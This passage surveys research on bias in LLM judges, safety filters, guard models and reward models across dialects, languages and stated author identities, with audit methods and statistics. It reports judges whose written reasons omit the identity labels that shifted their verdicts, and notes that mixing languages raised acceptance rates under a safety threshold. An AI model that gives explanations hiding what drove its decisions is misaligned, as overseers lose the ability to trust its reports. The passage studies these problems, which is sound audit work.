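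Low agreement between graders can come from random inconsistency or from steady differences in strictness. To distinguish the two, Dubois and colleagues simulate scores from the fitted model, remove each grader's general strictness and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. In their example, alpha rises substantially from below zero, so most of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. An auditor could remove the interaction with group in the same way to measure how much disagreement it causes.

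All of the paper's examples use simulated data. They show that the method can recover the kinds of differences built into the simulations, but they provide no evidence about real judges.

In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a related regression and test it on six real LLM judges. It treats a judge's hidden score as a multiple of the human one plus a weighted sum of other features, such as the length and sentiment of the response. An auditor could add the dialect of the question as a feature. Its weight would then estimate how far the judge's scores depart from people's for that dialect, with a confidence interval and a significance test.

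### Nine language models on a human hate speech scale

In August 2026, researchers applied the many-facet Rasch model to nine language models, using the comments and criteria of Kennedy and colleagues. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each criterion at the values estimated from human ratings. The models' ratings could therefore affect only the estimates of their thresholds and of the steps between rating categories. This avoids matching cases on the judge's own scores.

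The researchers first estimated each model's general threshold on the reference set of 70 comments. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human annotator, so they called comments hateful more readily. The table also gives each model's May 2026 score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability.

| Model | Flagging threshold (logits) | Capability score |
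|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 57.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 46.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 14.5 |

The gap between Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 is 1.09 logits, so Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring ratings are about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds (r = 0.52) and so to flag less.

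The thresholds also varied by criterion. When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, all nine models flagged it more readily than their general thresholds predicted. Their thresholds were generally higher for saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. In one comment, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. The researchers suggest that models read the extreme criteria literally but apply the "hate speech" label whenever negative language appears near the name of a group.

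The usual agreement statistics would have hidden much of this. Scales fitted separately to the human and model ratings put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. On the hate speech question, the models agreed with each other far more than people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 versus 0.66). Yet the models agreed less with the median human answer on this criterion than on any of the other nine.

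The order of the criteria also affected the ratings. When the researchers reversed the list, putting genocide first and sentiment last, most models' thresholds rose. The change was significant for the four models with the lowest capability scores: MiniMax M2.5, Grok 4.1, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3. Their odds of moving up a rating fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. A factor of 1.84 would reduce a 50% chance of the higher rating to 35%. Asking about one criterion at a time left Claude Opus 4.6's threshold unchanged but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 0.63 logits.

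An auditor who used different orders for different groups could easily mistake this effect for bias.

### Which groups' comments the models flagged more readily

To test for unequal treatment, the researchers used 5,990 comments aimed at 14 groups defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexuality. They estimated an interaction for each pairing of model and group. Of the 126 interactions, 82 were significant. Even at the 10% level, the loosest threshold the study marks, chance alone would produce only about 13 on average.

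| People the comments target | Models' thresholds, relative to their general ones |
|---|---|
| Muslims | Lower in all nine models |
| Jewish people | Lower in most models |
| Gay people | Generally higher |
| Black people | Generally higher in the more capable models, lower in the less capable ones |

The models therefore flagged comments about Muslims more readily than comments about other groups that the human scale rated equally hateful. A live filter with that pattern would remove more anti-Muslim abuse, but also more harmless discussion of Muslims. It would leave more abuse of gay people online. Llama 3.3 and Grok 4.1 had the most significant interactions, so they were the most sensitive to the group a comment targeted.

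The human scale may explain part of the pattern. If annotators underrated how hateful comments about Muslims were, all nine models would appear to flag those comments too readily. This is a realistic concern because Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black annotators' odds of giving a higher rating were typically 1.42 times as high for comments targeting Black people as for comments targeting white people, whereas white annotators showed almost no difference.

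The models' split over comments about Black people is harder to attribute to an error in the human scores, because such an error would push all the models in the same direction. At least some of the models must treat these comments differently from comments about other groups.

The study groups comments by target rather than by author, so a Muslim describing the abuse she has received and a stranger abusing her would both count as writing about Muslims. A judge with a low threshold for such comments may well silence some of the people it is supposed to protect, but the study cannot show how often. It also cannot show whether a judge treats the same statement differently in African American English and Standard American English. The comments were mostly in English, and each model rated each comment only once.

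### Twelve judges of school essays

Another 2026 study tested language models as essay graders. The researchers pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. They uploaded the plan to a public archive only afterwards, so its date can be confirmed only from their own records. Twelve judges from four providers graded 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, the ENEM, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The rest were English essays from a 2012 automated scoring competition.

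On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The correlations between judges' scores and human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama's correlation was 0.50 and Sonnet's was 0.53, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would see almost no difference between them, even though their average scores were 219 points apart. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves it unchanged.

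The two trained human raters varied less than the judges on the English essays. Their averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. A spread across 11 judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, so standard deviations give a fairer comparison. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'.

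A judge's strictness matters most when its score decides an outcome. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed on their human score but failed when the judge Nova Lite scored them. After the researchers estimated Nova Lite's average strictness from 100 human-scored essays and corrected for it, 10% of essays failed wrongly and 16% passed wrongly. The same correction would work for a safety judge with a badly placed flagging threshold, but it would not remove any unequal treatment of groups.

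The many-facet Rasch model fitted these data poorly in one respect. It treats ratings as independent once its main terms are accounted for, but a judge's scores on different criteria were much more alike than independence would predict. The researchers therefore checked every conclusion about strictness against simple averages, which gave the same ranking of judges.

Scores on different criteria may be similar partly because of a halo effect, in which a general impression of the essay influences every score. When judges and people graded the same essays on the same criteria, the study found no credible evidence that the judges showed a stronger halo effect. An initial comparison had suggested that they did, but it used different essays and criteria. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect, and might help with safety judges too.

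### Strictness that changes with the version and the task

The study compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes in strictness were larger than chance would explain, even after correcting for testing five pairs. The changes went in different directions, and Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. The researchers had predicted "silent drift", in which strictness would change while agreement with human scores stayed the same, but agreement also changed in four of the five pairs. Re-scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions of a model measures the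 change in strictness directly.

Changing model versions partway through an audit can create false evidence of bias. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 scored 80% of the reference group's essays and 20% of the focal group's, and Sonnet 4.6 scored the rest. The 133-point drop between versions would lower the focal group's average by 80 points relative to the reference group's, even if both versions treated the groups equally.

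A judge's strictness also depended on the task. Llama 3.3 was the most lenient judge on the Portuguese essays and Sonnet 4.6 the strictest, but they were almost equally strict on the English ones, scoring them 19% and 18% of the score range below the human raters. The researchers put the two collections on a common scale and found that judges' strictness changed by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. They flagged the change as substantial for five of the 11 judges.

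Language is only one possible cause, because the collections also differ in genre, scoring scale, student population and human raters. When the researchers replaced the five separate criteria with a single overall score on the same Portuguese essays, the judges' strictness shifted by amounts ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, almost as much as it differed between the collections. Rewording the English rubric also changed the judges' order of strictness considerably, but rewording the Portuguese one did not. A safety judge could likewise seem harsher in Hindi than in English because the rubric or the mix of questions differs.

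### Regression to the mean

At first, the judges also seemed to treat weak and strong essays differently. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the fifth of the Portuguese essays that humans scored lowest, and 216 points below on the fifth that humans scored highest. This looks like compression, in which a judge avoids the extremes of the scale.

Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern without any fault in the judge. Human scores contain random errors, and many of the lowest-scoring essays received scores below their true quality. Suppose the average score is 500 and 70% of the variation in human scores reflects true quality. An essay with a human score of 300 then has an expected true quality of 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 500 = 360. On average, a fair judge would score that essay 60 points higher than the human rater did, and would score an essay rated 700 60 points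 lower.

The researchers checked for this on the English essays, which had each been scored by two human raters. They sorted the essays by the first rater's score, then compared the judge's scores with the second rater's. An essay that was unlucky with the first rater is no more likely than any other to be unlucky with the second, so regression to the mean affects the judge and the second rater equally and cancels out. Compression remained for all 11 judges on two of the four sets of essays. It was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth, where judges were relatively generous to strong essays. So the compression is real for some tasks, but the figures for the Portuguese essays probably exaggerate it.

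The same error can make a fair judge look biased against a group. Suppose the human scores are as reliable as before, but the focal group's true average is 450 and the reference group's is 550. Among essays with a human score of 500, the expected true quality is 485 for the focal group and 515 for the reference group. An unbiased judge would score the focal essays 30 points lower, on average, than the matched reference essays.

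The two-rater check would work here too. After matching essays on the first rater's score, an auditor would compare the judge with the second rater within each group. A fair judge and the second rater would both average 485 in one group and 515 in the other. The check requires the second rater to be fair to both groups. The essay researchers could not try it because neither collection records who the writers were.

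## Experiments that change only the dialect or language

An auditor can give the judge the same case in two dialects instead of matching different cases. If both versions have the same meaning, they should get the same verdict, and any consistent difference comes from the judge.

Many earlier studies compared different texts. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets in 2019, and all five predicted abuse more often in African American English than in Standard American English. Because the tweets themselves differed, some of that gap could reflect differences in their impact. In the same year, Sap and colleagues changed only what human raters knew, and found that raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

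### How paired rewrites work

*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) tests how changes in language affect GPT-4o's scores on 5,875 school essays. An algorithm inserted spelling errors or mixed in Spanish, for example by replacing "ocean" with "océano". GPT-4o scored each version, with instructions to grade the content and ignore language errors. Real differences in ability between monolingual and multilingual pupils can't affect the result, because each essay is compared only with other versions of itself.

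With safe-or-unsafe verdicts, only the pairs that get two different verdicts provide evidence of unequal treatment. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 pairs and gives these verdicts:

| | Dialect version flagged | Dialect version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Standard version passed | 50 | 850 |

The judge flags 13% of the dialect versions and 10% of the standard ones. McNemar's test checks whether the 50 and the 20 differ by more than chance would explain:

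$$\chi^2=\frac{(|50-20|-1)^2}{50+20}\approx 12.0,\qquad p\approx 0.0005.$$

This is the Mantel-Haenszel test with each pair as its own stratum, so the design is a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis with exact matching. The common odds ratio is 50/20 = 2.5.

However, the matching depends on the quality of the rewrite. The rewrite must preserve the meaning, because a faulty translation can create a gap by itself. It must also read like something a speaker of the dialect would write, or the judge may be reacting to odd text. It must not change anything else, such as length, politeness or the amount of slang.

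A judge can also give a different verdict when it scores the same text again. Meng and colleagues therefore scored every original essay twice and used the difference as a baseline. This mattered most for the quarter of essays with the lowest first scores, because regression to the mean raised their average when GPT-4o scored them again. Versions with Spanish mixed in also scored higher than the originals had at first, but the increase was smaller than for the unchanged essays. Without the repeat scores, mixing in Spanish would have appeared to help weak writers.

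Averages can also hide large changes in individual scores. When the algorithm replaced 40% of the eligible words with Spanish cognates, one weak essay rose from 0.15 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another fell from 0.45 to 0. These are among the most extreme cases, but the scores of rewritten essays varied more than repeat scores did in almost every condition.

Experiments with paired rewrites still need safety labels, because comparing a judge's verdicts on two versions can show that they differ but not which one is right. For example, if the judge flags only the dialect version of a harmful request, its mistake is passing the standard version.

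### Three image filters and five English dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used paired rewrites to test filters for text-to-image systems. They used 2,216 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, which produced 23,080 pairs. They dropped harmful prompts that GPT-5.4 refused to rewrite in any of the dialects, so the sample may lack some of the most extreme ones.

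Three filters then screened the prompt text. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier, LatentGuard compares each prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and the OpenAI Moderation API is a commercial service. The top row of the table gives the percentage of prompts flagged in Standard American English, and the other rows give the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
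|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | +16.8 | +16.5 | +4.3 | +15.1 | −3.1 |
| Chicano | +28.2 | +4.5 | −1.0 | +7.9 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | +2.4 | +4.8 | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| Indian | +0.1 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican | −7.5 | +1.6 | +2.7 | +4.4 | −4.6 |

NSFW-T raised far more false alarms in Chicano and African American English, while OpenAI's filter missed more harmful prompts in most of the dialects. OpenAI's false alarm rate stayed at about 0.2% in every dialect. LatentGuard detected 37% of harmful prompts in Standard American English and 52% in African American English, so its unequal treatment consisted mainly of missing more harm in the standard dialect. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, although flagging those prompts is correct.

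NSFW-T also makes different kinds of errors in different dialects. In African American English, its odds of flagging a prompt were 2.6 times as high for harmless prompts and 2.9 times as high for harmful ones, which is close to uniform DIF. In Chicano English, the odds were 4.2 times as high for harmless prompts but only 1.3 times as high for harmful ones. This is non-uniform DIF, because the filter was worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Jamaican English, it was slightly better at distinguishing them.

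### Dialect or unfamiliar text

A filter might flag dialect only because it handles any unusual text badly. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts. They adjusted the number of typos until the version with typos was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measuring distance with CLIP, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers. They then subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect.

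Chicano English raised NSFW-T's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts by 28.17 points, while typos lowered it by 0.12. This 28.29-point difference is the largest gap in the study. LatentGuard's false-alarm rate rose by 4.3 points for African American English, but typos alone raised it by 3.1, so most of the increase was not specific to the dialect.

The typo control rules out garbled spelling as the main cause of NSFW-T's false alarms, but not informal wording. In one harmless prompt, a boy performs a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard. In the African American English version, he is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". NSFW-T scored the original 0.05, the African American English version 0.92, and the original with typos 0.04. The filter may have reacted to "sick" rather than to the dialect's grammar. An informal rewrite in Standard American English would be a useful second control.

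Kim and colleagues checked whether the dialect prompts kept their meaning by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every one back into standard English. A third model gave the original and the back-translation the same harm rating in 94.9% of pairs. This is good evidence that the requests stayed about equally harmful. But a translator can turn "sick" back into "impressive", so the check could miss slang that GPT-5.4 had added. No native speakers reviewed the prompts.

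Indian English showed almost no gap on any of the three filters. For harmful prompts, this may be because the rewrites barely changed them. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.97, compared with 0.70 to 0.90 for the other dialects. Similarity doesn't explain the results for harmless prompts, because Indian and Singaporean English were about equally far from the originals but only Singaporean English caused more false alarms from NSFW-T. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters associate certain dialects with harm, rather than penalising unfamiliar grammar in general.

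PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a safety instruction to the prompt inside the image generator, did affect Indian English. It noticeably distorted about 20% of harmless images requested in Standard American English, 40% of those requested in Indian English, and 42% to 50% of those requested in the other dialects. The measure is crude because it counts any large loss of resemblance between the image and the request, even if only the layout changed.

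Training data may explain some of these gaps. Kim and colleagues trained copies of the NSFW-T architecture with different proportions of dialect text. False-alarm rates differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 points with no dialect text, 5.2 points with 0.5%, and 0.1 points with 1%. The results varied widely between training runs at the lowest proportions. The training and test prompts also came from the same rewriting model, so a filter trained this way could still fail on text written by real speakers.

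### Writing style in automated grading

Informal wording can lower a score even when it belongs to no particular dialect. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

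| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six essay penalties were statistically significant. Llama took about two points off almost every essay for informal language. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 penalties was significant, Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Its p-value was 0.017, so it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests.

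Jadhav and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A grader can check that x = 4 however the student explains it, but has to form an overall impression of an essay. The experiment may exaggerate the contrast because both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, which left little room for differences to appear. The rewriting may also have contributed, because an essay's content is harder to preserve than an equation. A casual rewrite can make an argument less precise, and no independent reader checked whether the rewritten essays were still equally good.

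If subjectivity is the cause, a safety judge should be more vulnerable when it scores a response's overall helpfulness or risk than when it checks for a specific fact, such as a maximum dose. The experiment also suggests that telling a judge to ignore style will not be enough.

### Machine-made dialect and text by real speakers

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reverses the usual procedure by starting with 17,479 real tweets in African American English, so the dialect side of each pair is genuine. Gemini 3 Flash translated the tweets into Standard American English and then back. Three native speakers reviewed 2,000 examples, and in 91.3% of them all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived.

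Six open models then labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma-3 gave the original and its standard translation the same label 85% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 47% of the time. To exclude translation errors, the study also calculated agreement using only tweets whose back-translation received the same label as the original from the model and sounded natural to native speakers. Any distortion in the first translation would probably carry over into the back-translation. This restriction removed only 5% to 18% of the disagreement, so translation errors explain little of it.

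Random inconsistency explains much more of the disagreement between dialects for some models than for others. Judging from the study's figures, Gemma-3 gave the two African American English versions the same label about 97% of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B did so only about 53% of the time. Gemma-3 was much less consistent across dialects than within one, which points to a dialect effect. Llama-3.1-70B was nearly as inconsistent within the dialect as across dialects, so its low agreement across dialects is weak evidence of bias. These percentages are approximate because the restricted measure used a smaller set of tweets.

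Studies that rewrite standard text into dialect may underestimate the effect of real dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two earlier papers for this and argues that synthetic text loses features that speakers use. But language models can also overdo a dialect. Native speakers who reviewed the models' continuations of 200 African American English texts flagged 35% as exaggerated. A synthetic rewrite could therefore make a judge look either fairer or more biased than it is.

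Even when the dialect text comes from real tweets, the standard version is machine-made, so a judge that scores polished machine text higher would appear biased against the dialect. Comparing the standard translation with its back-translation into the dialect would help, since the same model wrote both.

It would be better to have people write both versions, but such collections are small. One has 346 texts in African American English with standard versions written by speakers of the dialect, and another has 2,019 tweets with standard versions written by crowdworkers. At the rates in the 1,000-pair example, the judge would flag only the dialect version in about 17 of 346 pairs and only the standard version in about 7. The p-value would be about 0.07, so an audit with 346 pairs could easily miss a bias of that size.

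In 2025, *Rejected Dialects* tested reward models on African American Language, using both machine-translated and human-written text. The models' accuracy, meaning how often they gave the higher score to the response that people preferred, was 4% lower on average for the dialect than for standard English. They also frequently scored text in the dialect below its standard English counterpart. Newer reward models could be better or worse.

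*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to a shortage of training text as a likely cause. Filters that clean training data disproportionately remove African American Language, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, gaps appeared when dialect made up 0.5% or less of the training prompts. These percentages are only loosely comparable, because a model learns a language from far more text than a small filter is trained on.

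Studies that compare real texts without rewriting them can still be informative if the texts are matched on human labels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers on real posts with many or few features of African American English. When human labelers had not marked an emotion as present, the best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in posts with many dialect features, and joy less often. GPT's false positive rate for joy was 1.6 times as high for posts with few dialect features as for posts with many. A safety judge that treats anger as a sign of danger could make similar errors, although the study's result depends on the human labels being fair.

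### The same responses in 23 languages

In July 2026, researchers tested whether automated evaluators score the same response equally in different languages. They used a benchmark of paired good and bad responses, translated into 23 languages, and examined the scores of the bad ones. Four language-model judges scored these responses from 1 to 5, and four reward models used their own scales.

All eight evaluators' average scores differed significantly between languages. Responses in languages with less training text generally got higher scores, so a bad response was more likely to pass in those languages. Across all tasks, the four judges' average was 3.51 in Greek and 3.25 in English. Hindi was an exception, with the highest average (3.71) even though the study classes it as a high-resource language.

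On the safety tasks, the pattern was clear for reward models but much weaker for judges. The reward models gave English the lowest average score of all 23 languages and Greek the highest. The judges' averages ranged from 2.41 in Polish to 2.91 in Hindi, with English at 2.59. The judges scored Ukrainian, Hebrew and Indonesian below English, although all three have less training text. A higher score does not always mean leniency toward harm, because some of the safety tasks involve harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the bad response to these may be an unnecessary refusal.

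Developers usually validate evaluators with pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the good response gets the higher score. This measure misses the language effect because both responses in a pair are in the same language. Suppose a judge scores a good response 4.0 and a harmful one 2.7 in English, and adds 0.5 to every score in Greek. The Greek scores are 4.5 and 3.2, so the judge ranks both pairs correctly. But if a filter passes anything that scores at least 3, the harmful response passes in Greek and not in English.

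The actual evaluators could exceed 90% pairwise accuracy even when their acceptance rates under a single threshold differed by up to 43% between languages. Benchmarks and live filters often use a single threshold, so a judge that ranks responses well can still be unsuitable for deciding which ones are safe.

The researchers suspected that evaluators give higher scores when they are uncertain. Average scores were higher in languages whose text was harder for the reward models to predict (a rank correlation of 0.81). But uncertainty is only part of the explanation, because language still affected the scores after the researchers controlled for predictability. Within a single language, harder-to-predict text often got lower scores on chat tasks.

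Setting a separate threshold for each language reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61% on average. It could not eliminate them, because the size of the language effect varied between responses. Users can also change which threshold applies by mixing languages. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, the English threshold applied and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

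The conclusions depend on the translations being equivalent. Dhar and colleagues found that translation can change how hard a benchmark question is. It could also soften a harmful response. Clumsy translation alone would more likely lower scores than raise them, so it probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

### Guard models in African languages

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier (also called a guard model), on 83,660 requests in each of eight languages for articles about false claims. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the English requests but only 9.1% of those in Igbo, a language of Nigeria. The difference is about 2 logits, roughly three times the threshold for ETS class C.

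Training data alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the same model flagged more requests in Urdu (50.3%) and Arabic (46.7%) than in English. Some false claims fall outside the model's harm categories, which lowers the rate in every language but can't explain the differences between languages. Since every request was for misinformation, the experiment measures only how often the model misses harmful requests. It can't distinguish a high threshold for flagging Igbo requests from an inability to understand them.

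*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026), a dataset covering ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, makes that distinction possible. Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each of about 500 local scenarios per language. In one Congolese scenario about fake refugee charities, one safe prompt asks how to register a charity and one unsafe prompt requests a phishing email. Three people from the relevant country labelled each prompt, and all three agreed on whether it was safe for 98.8% of prompts. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts.

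Guard models generally did worse in the African languages than on the same prompts in English, but they made different kinds of errors. Llama Guard models and WildGuard, another open guard model, mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guard models, including ShieldGemma and PolyGuard, mostly flagged harmless ones. Users of the same language could therefore get too little protection from one guard model and too many blocked questions from another. Commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

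The high agreement among labellers suggests that most prompts were clear-cut. Guard models might differ more on borderline prompts, where a small change in threshold matters most. The unsafe prompts also came from instructions to write something highly dangerous or illegal, so error rates could differ on milder requests from real users.

A judge sometimes gives no verdict. Azime and colleagues tried three models as judges of other models' responses and counted how often the judgment failed or was blocked.

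| Judge | Unsafe prompts in English | Unsafe prompts in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When Gemini is the judge, deleting the missing verdicts would remove about seven times as large a share of unsafe cases in African languages as in English. If the blocked cases tend to be the most harmful, the remaining ones will not be equivalent across languages, even though the original prompts were. An auditor can avoid this by dropping both versions of a pair when either lacks a verdict, and by reporting the missing verdicts for each language as a separate result.

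## Experiments that change only the stated identity

An auditor can add a label such as "written by a Black author" without changing the text, so any consistent change in the verdict comes from the label. Dialect can also hint at who wrote a text, but changing the dialect requires rewriting the text.

### Identity labels on pairs of texts

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested labels on six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. All six are now well behind the best models. Each judge picked the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. A sentence about each text described its author as male or female, Black or white, old or young, or educated or uneducated. Other labels gave the text's date or its source, such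 as a human or a language model.

The judges saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. A judge picks the same text both times unless it follows the labels. The study defines its "verdict shift rate" as the share of pairs in which the verdict changed, but its tables report a net figure, the change in how often the judge picked the first text. If a judge favoured the Black author in 20 of 100 pairs and the white author in another 20, the net shift would be zero even though 40% of its verdicts had changed.

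By this net measure, gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 percentage points and ethnicity labels by at most 8, with no consistent direction across judges. Education and age labels had much larger effects. The table compares some of the net shifts with how often the judges' explanations mentioned the label.

| Judge | Texts | Label | Net shift (points) | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
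| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Gender | 6 toward female | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Stories | Ethnicity | 8 toward Black | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers | Ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | Answers | Ethnicity | 3 toward white | 46% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Age | 29 toward old | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Education | 65 toward educated | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Education | 74 toward educated | 13% |

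Qwen3's 74-point shift means it chose the "educated" author's story both times in at least 74 of the 100 pairs. The smaller shifts are harder to interpret. Llama's 8-point shift could come from eight pairs that favoured the Black author and none that favoured the white one, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). It could also come from 14 pairs in one direction and six in the other, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.12).

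Label effects can differ between texts, and averaging over many documents could hide these differences because opposite effects cancel out. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival AI model as its author. Gemini rated a text on another subject 0.28 points lower under a rival's label.

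Other studies also suggest that the effect depends on which identity the label states. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and had GPT-4o judge the texts again. The results for 19 categories of persuasive language kept almost the same order (rank correlations of 0.991 and 0.987), although a rank correlation would miss an equal shift in every category. Nationality had a more consistent effect in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Four models all agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to a person from China.

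### Why a judge's reasons are poor evidence

In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, the judges' explanations were an unreliable guide to their bias. Claude 3 Haiku's explanations revealed almost none of its preference for educated authors. Almost half of Qwen3's explanations for the factual answers mentioned ethnicity, but its net shift was only 3 points. No judge's explanations mentioned gender.

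*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the experiment, had the same problem. It tested only date and source labels, on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Neither judge's explanations mentioned a label.

The output format may partly explain this. Both experiments asked for the verdict before the reason, so the judges probably chose before writing their reasons. But reasoning written before a decision can leave out the same influences. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found factors, including gender, race, religion and ethnicity, that significantly changed a model's decisions but that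 its step-by-step reasoning did not cite as a justification.

Auditors can still use explanations to choose which labels to test, but to find out whether a label affects verdicts, they have to change the label and count how many verdicts change in each direction.

### An identity label inside the model

A model's internal activity may reveal influences that its explanations omit. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) studied seven kinds of scoring bias, including bias related to an author's stated identity. They added a note to each of 4,500 answers, describing the answer's author as either an "LGBTQ+ advocate" or a "known extremist".

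The judge Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. The extremist note lowered the average by 0.94 points and the advocate note by 0.19. The extremist note had its largest effects, about 2 points, on two benchmarks about social reasoning and social bias.

Neither author note is a plain demographic label. "Known extremist" is an accusation that might reasonably make a reader trust an answer less, and an advocate is not necessarily gay or transgender. Human raters compared 250 pairs of answers with and without such notes and rated their quality as practically equal, so the judge reacted more strongly than people did. The experiment had no neutral author note for comparison, so the 0.19-point drop could be a reaction to any added note.

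To find the effect inside the model, Xu and colleagues recorded its hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model computes at each layer. For each answer whose score fell by at least 2 points after the extremist note, they subtracted the hidden state without the note from the hidden state with it. They then found the main direction that these differences shared.

Next, they added this direction to the hidden state while the model judged answers that had no note. The table shows how far the distribution of scores moved.

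| Direction added to the hidden state | Shift in scores (points) |
|---|---|
| Extremist note | 2.65 |
| Directions from other kinds of bias, average | 1.04 |
| Random directions of the same length, average | 0.28 |

Intervening on the hidden state therefore changed scores, and not just because any disturbance would. But directions taken from other biases, such as the effect of bad reviews, also changed scores more than a third as much as the "identity" direction did, so part of that direction may simply represent a lower score.

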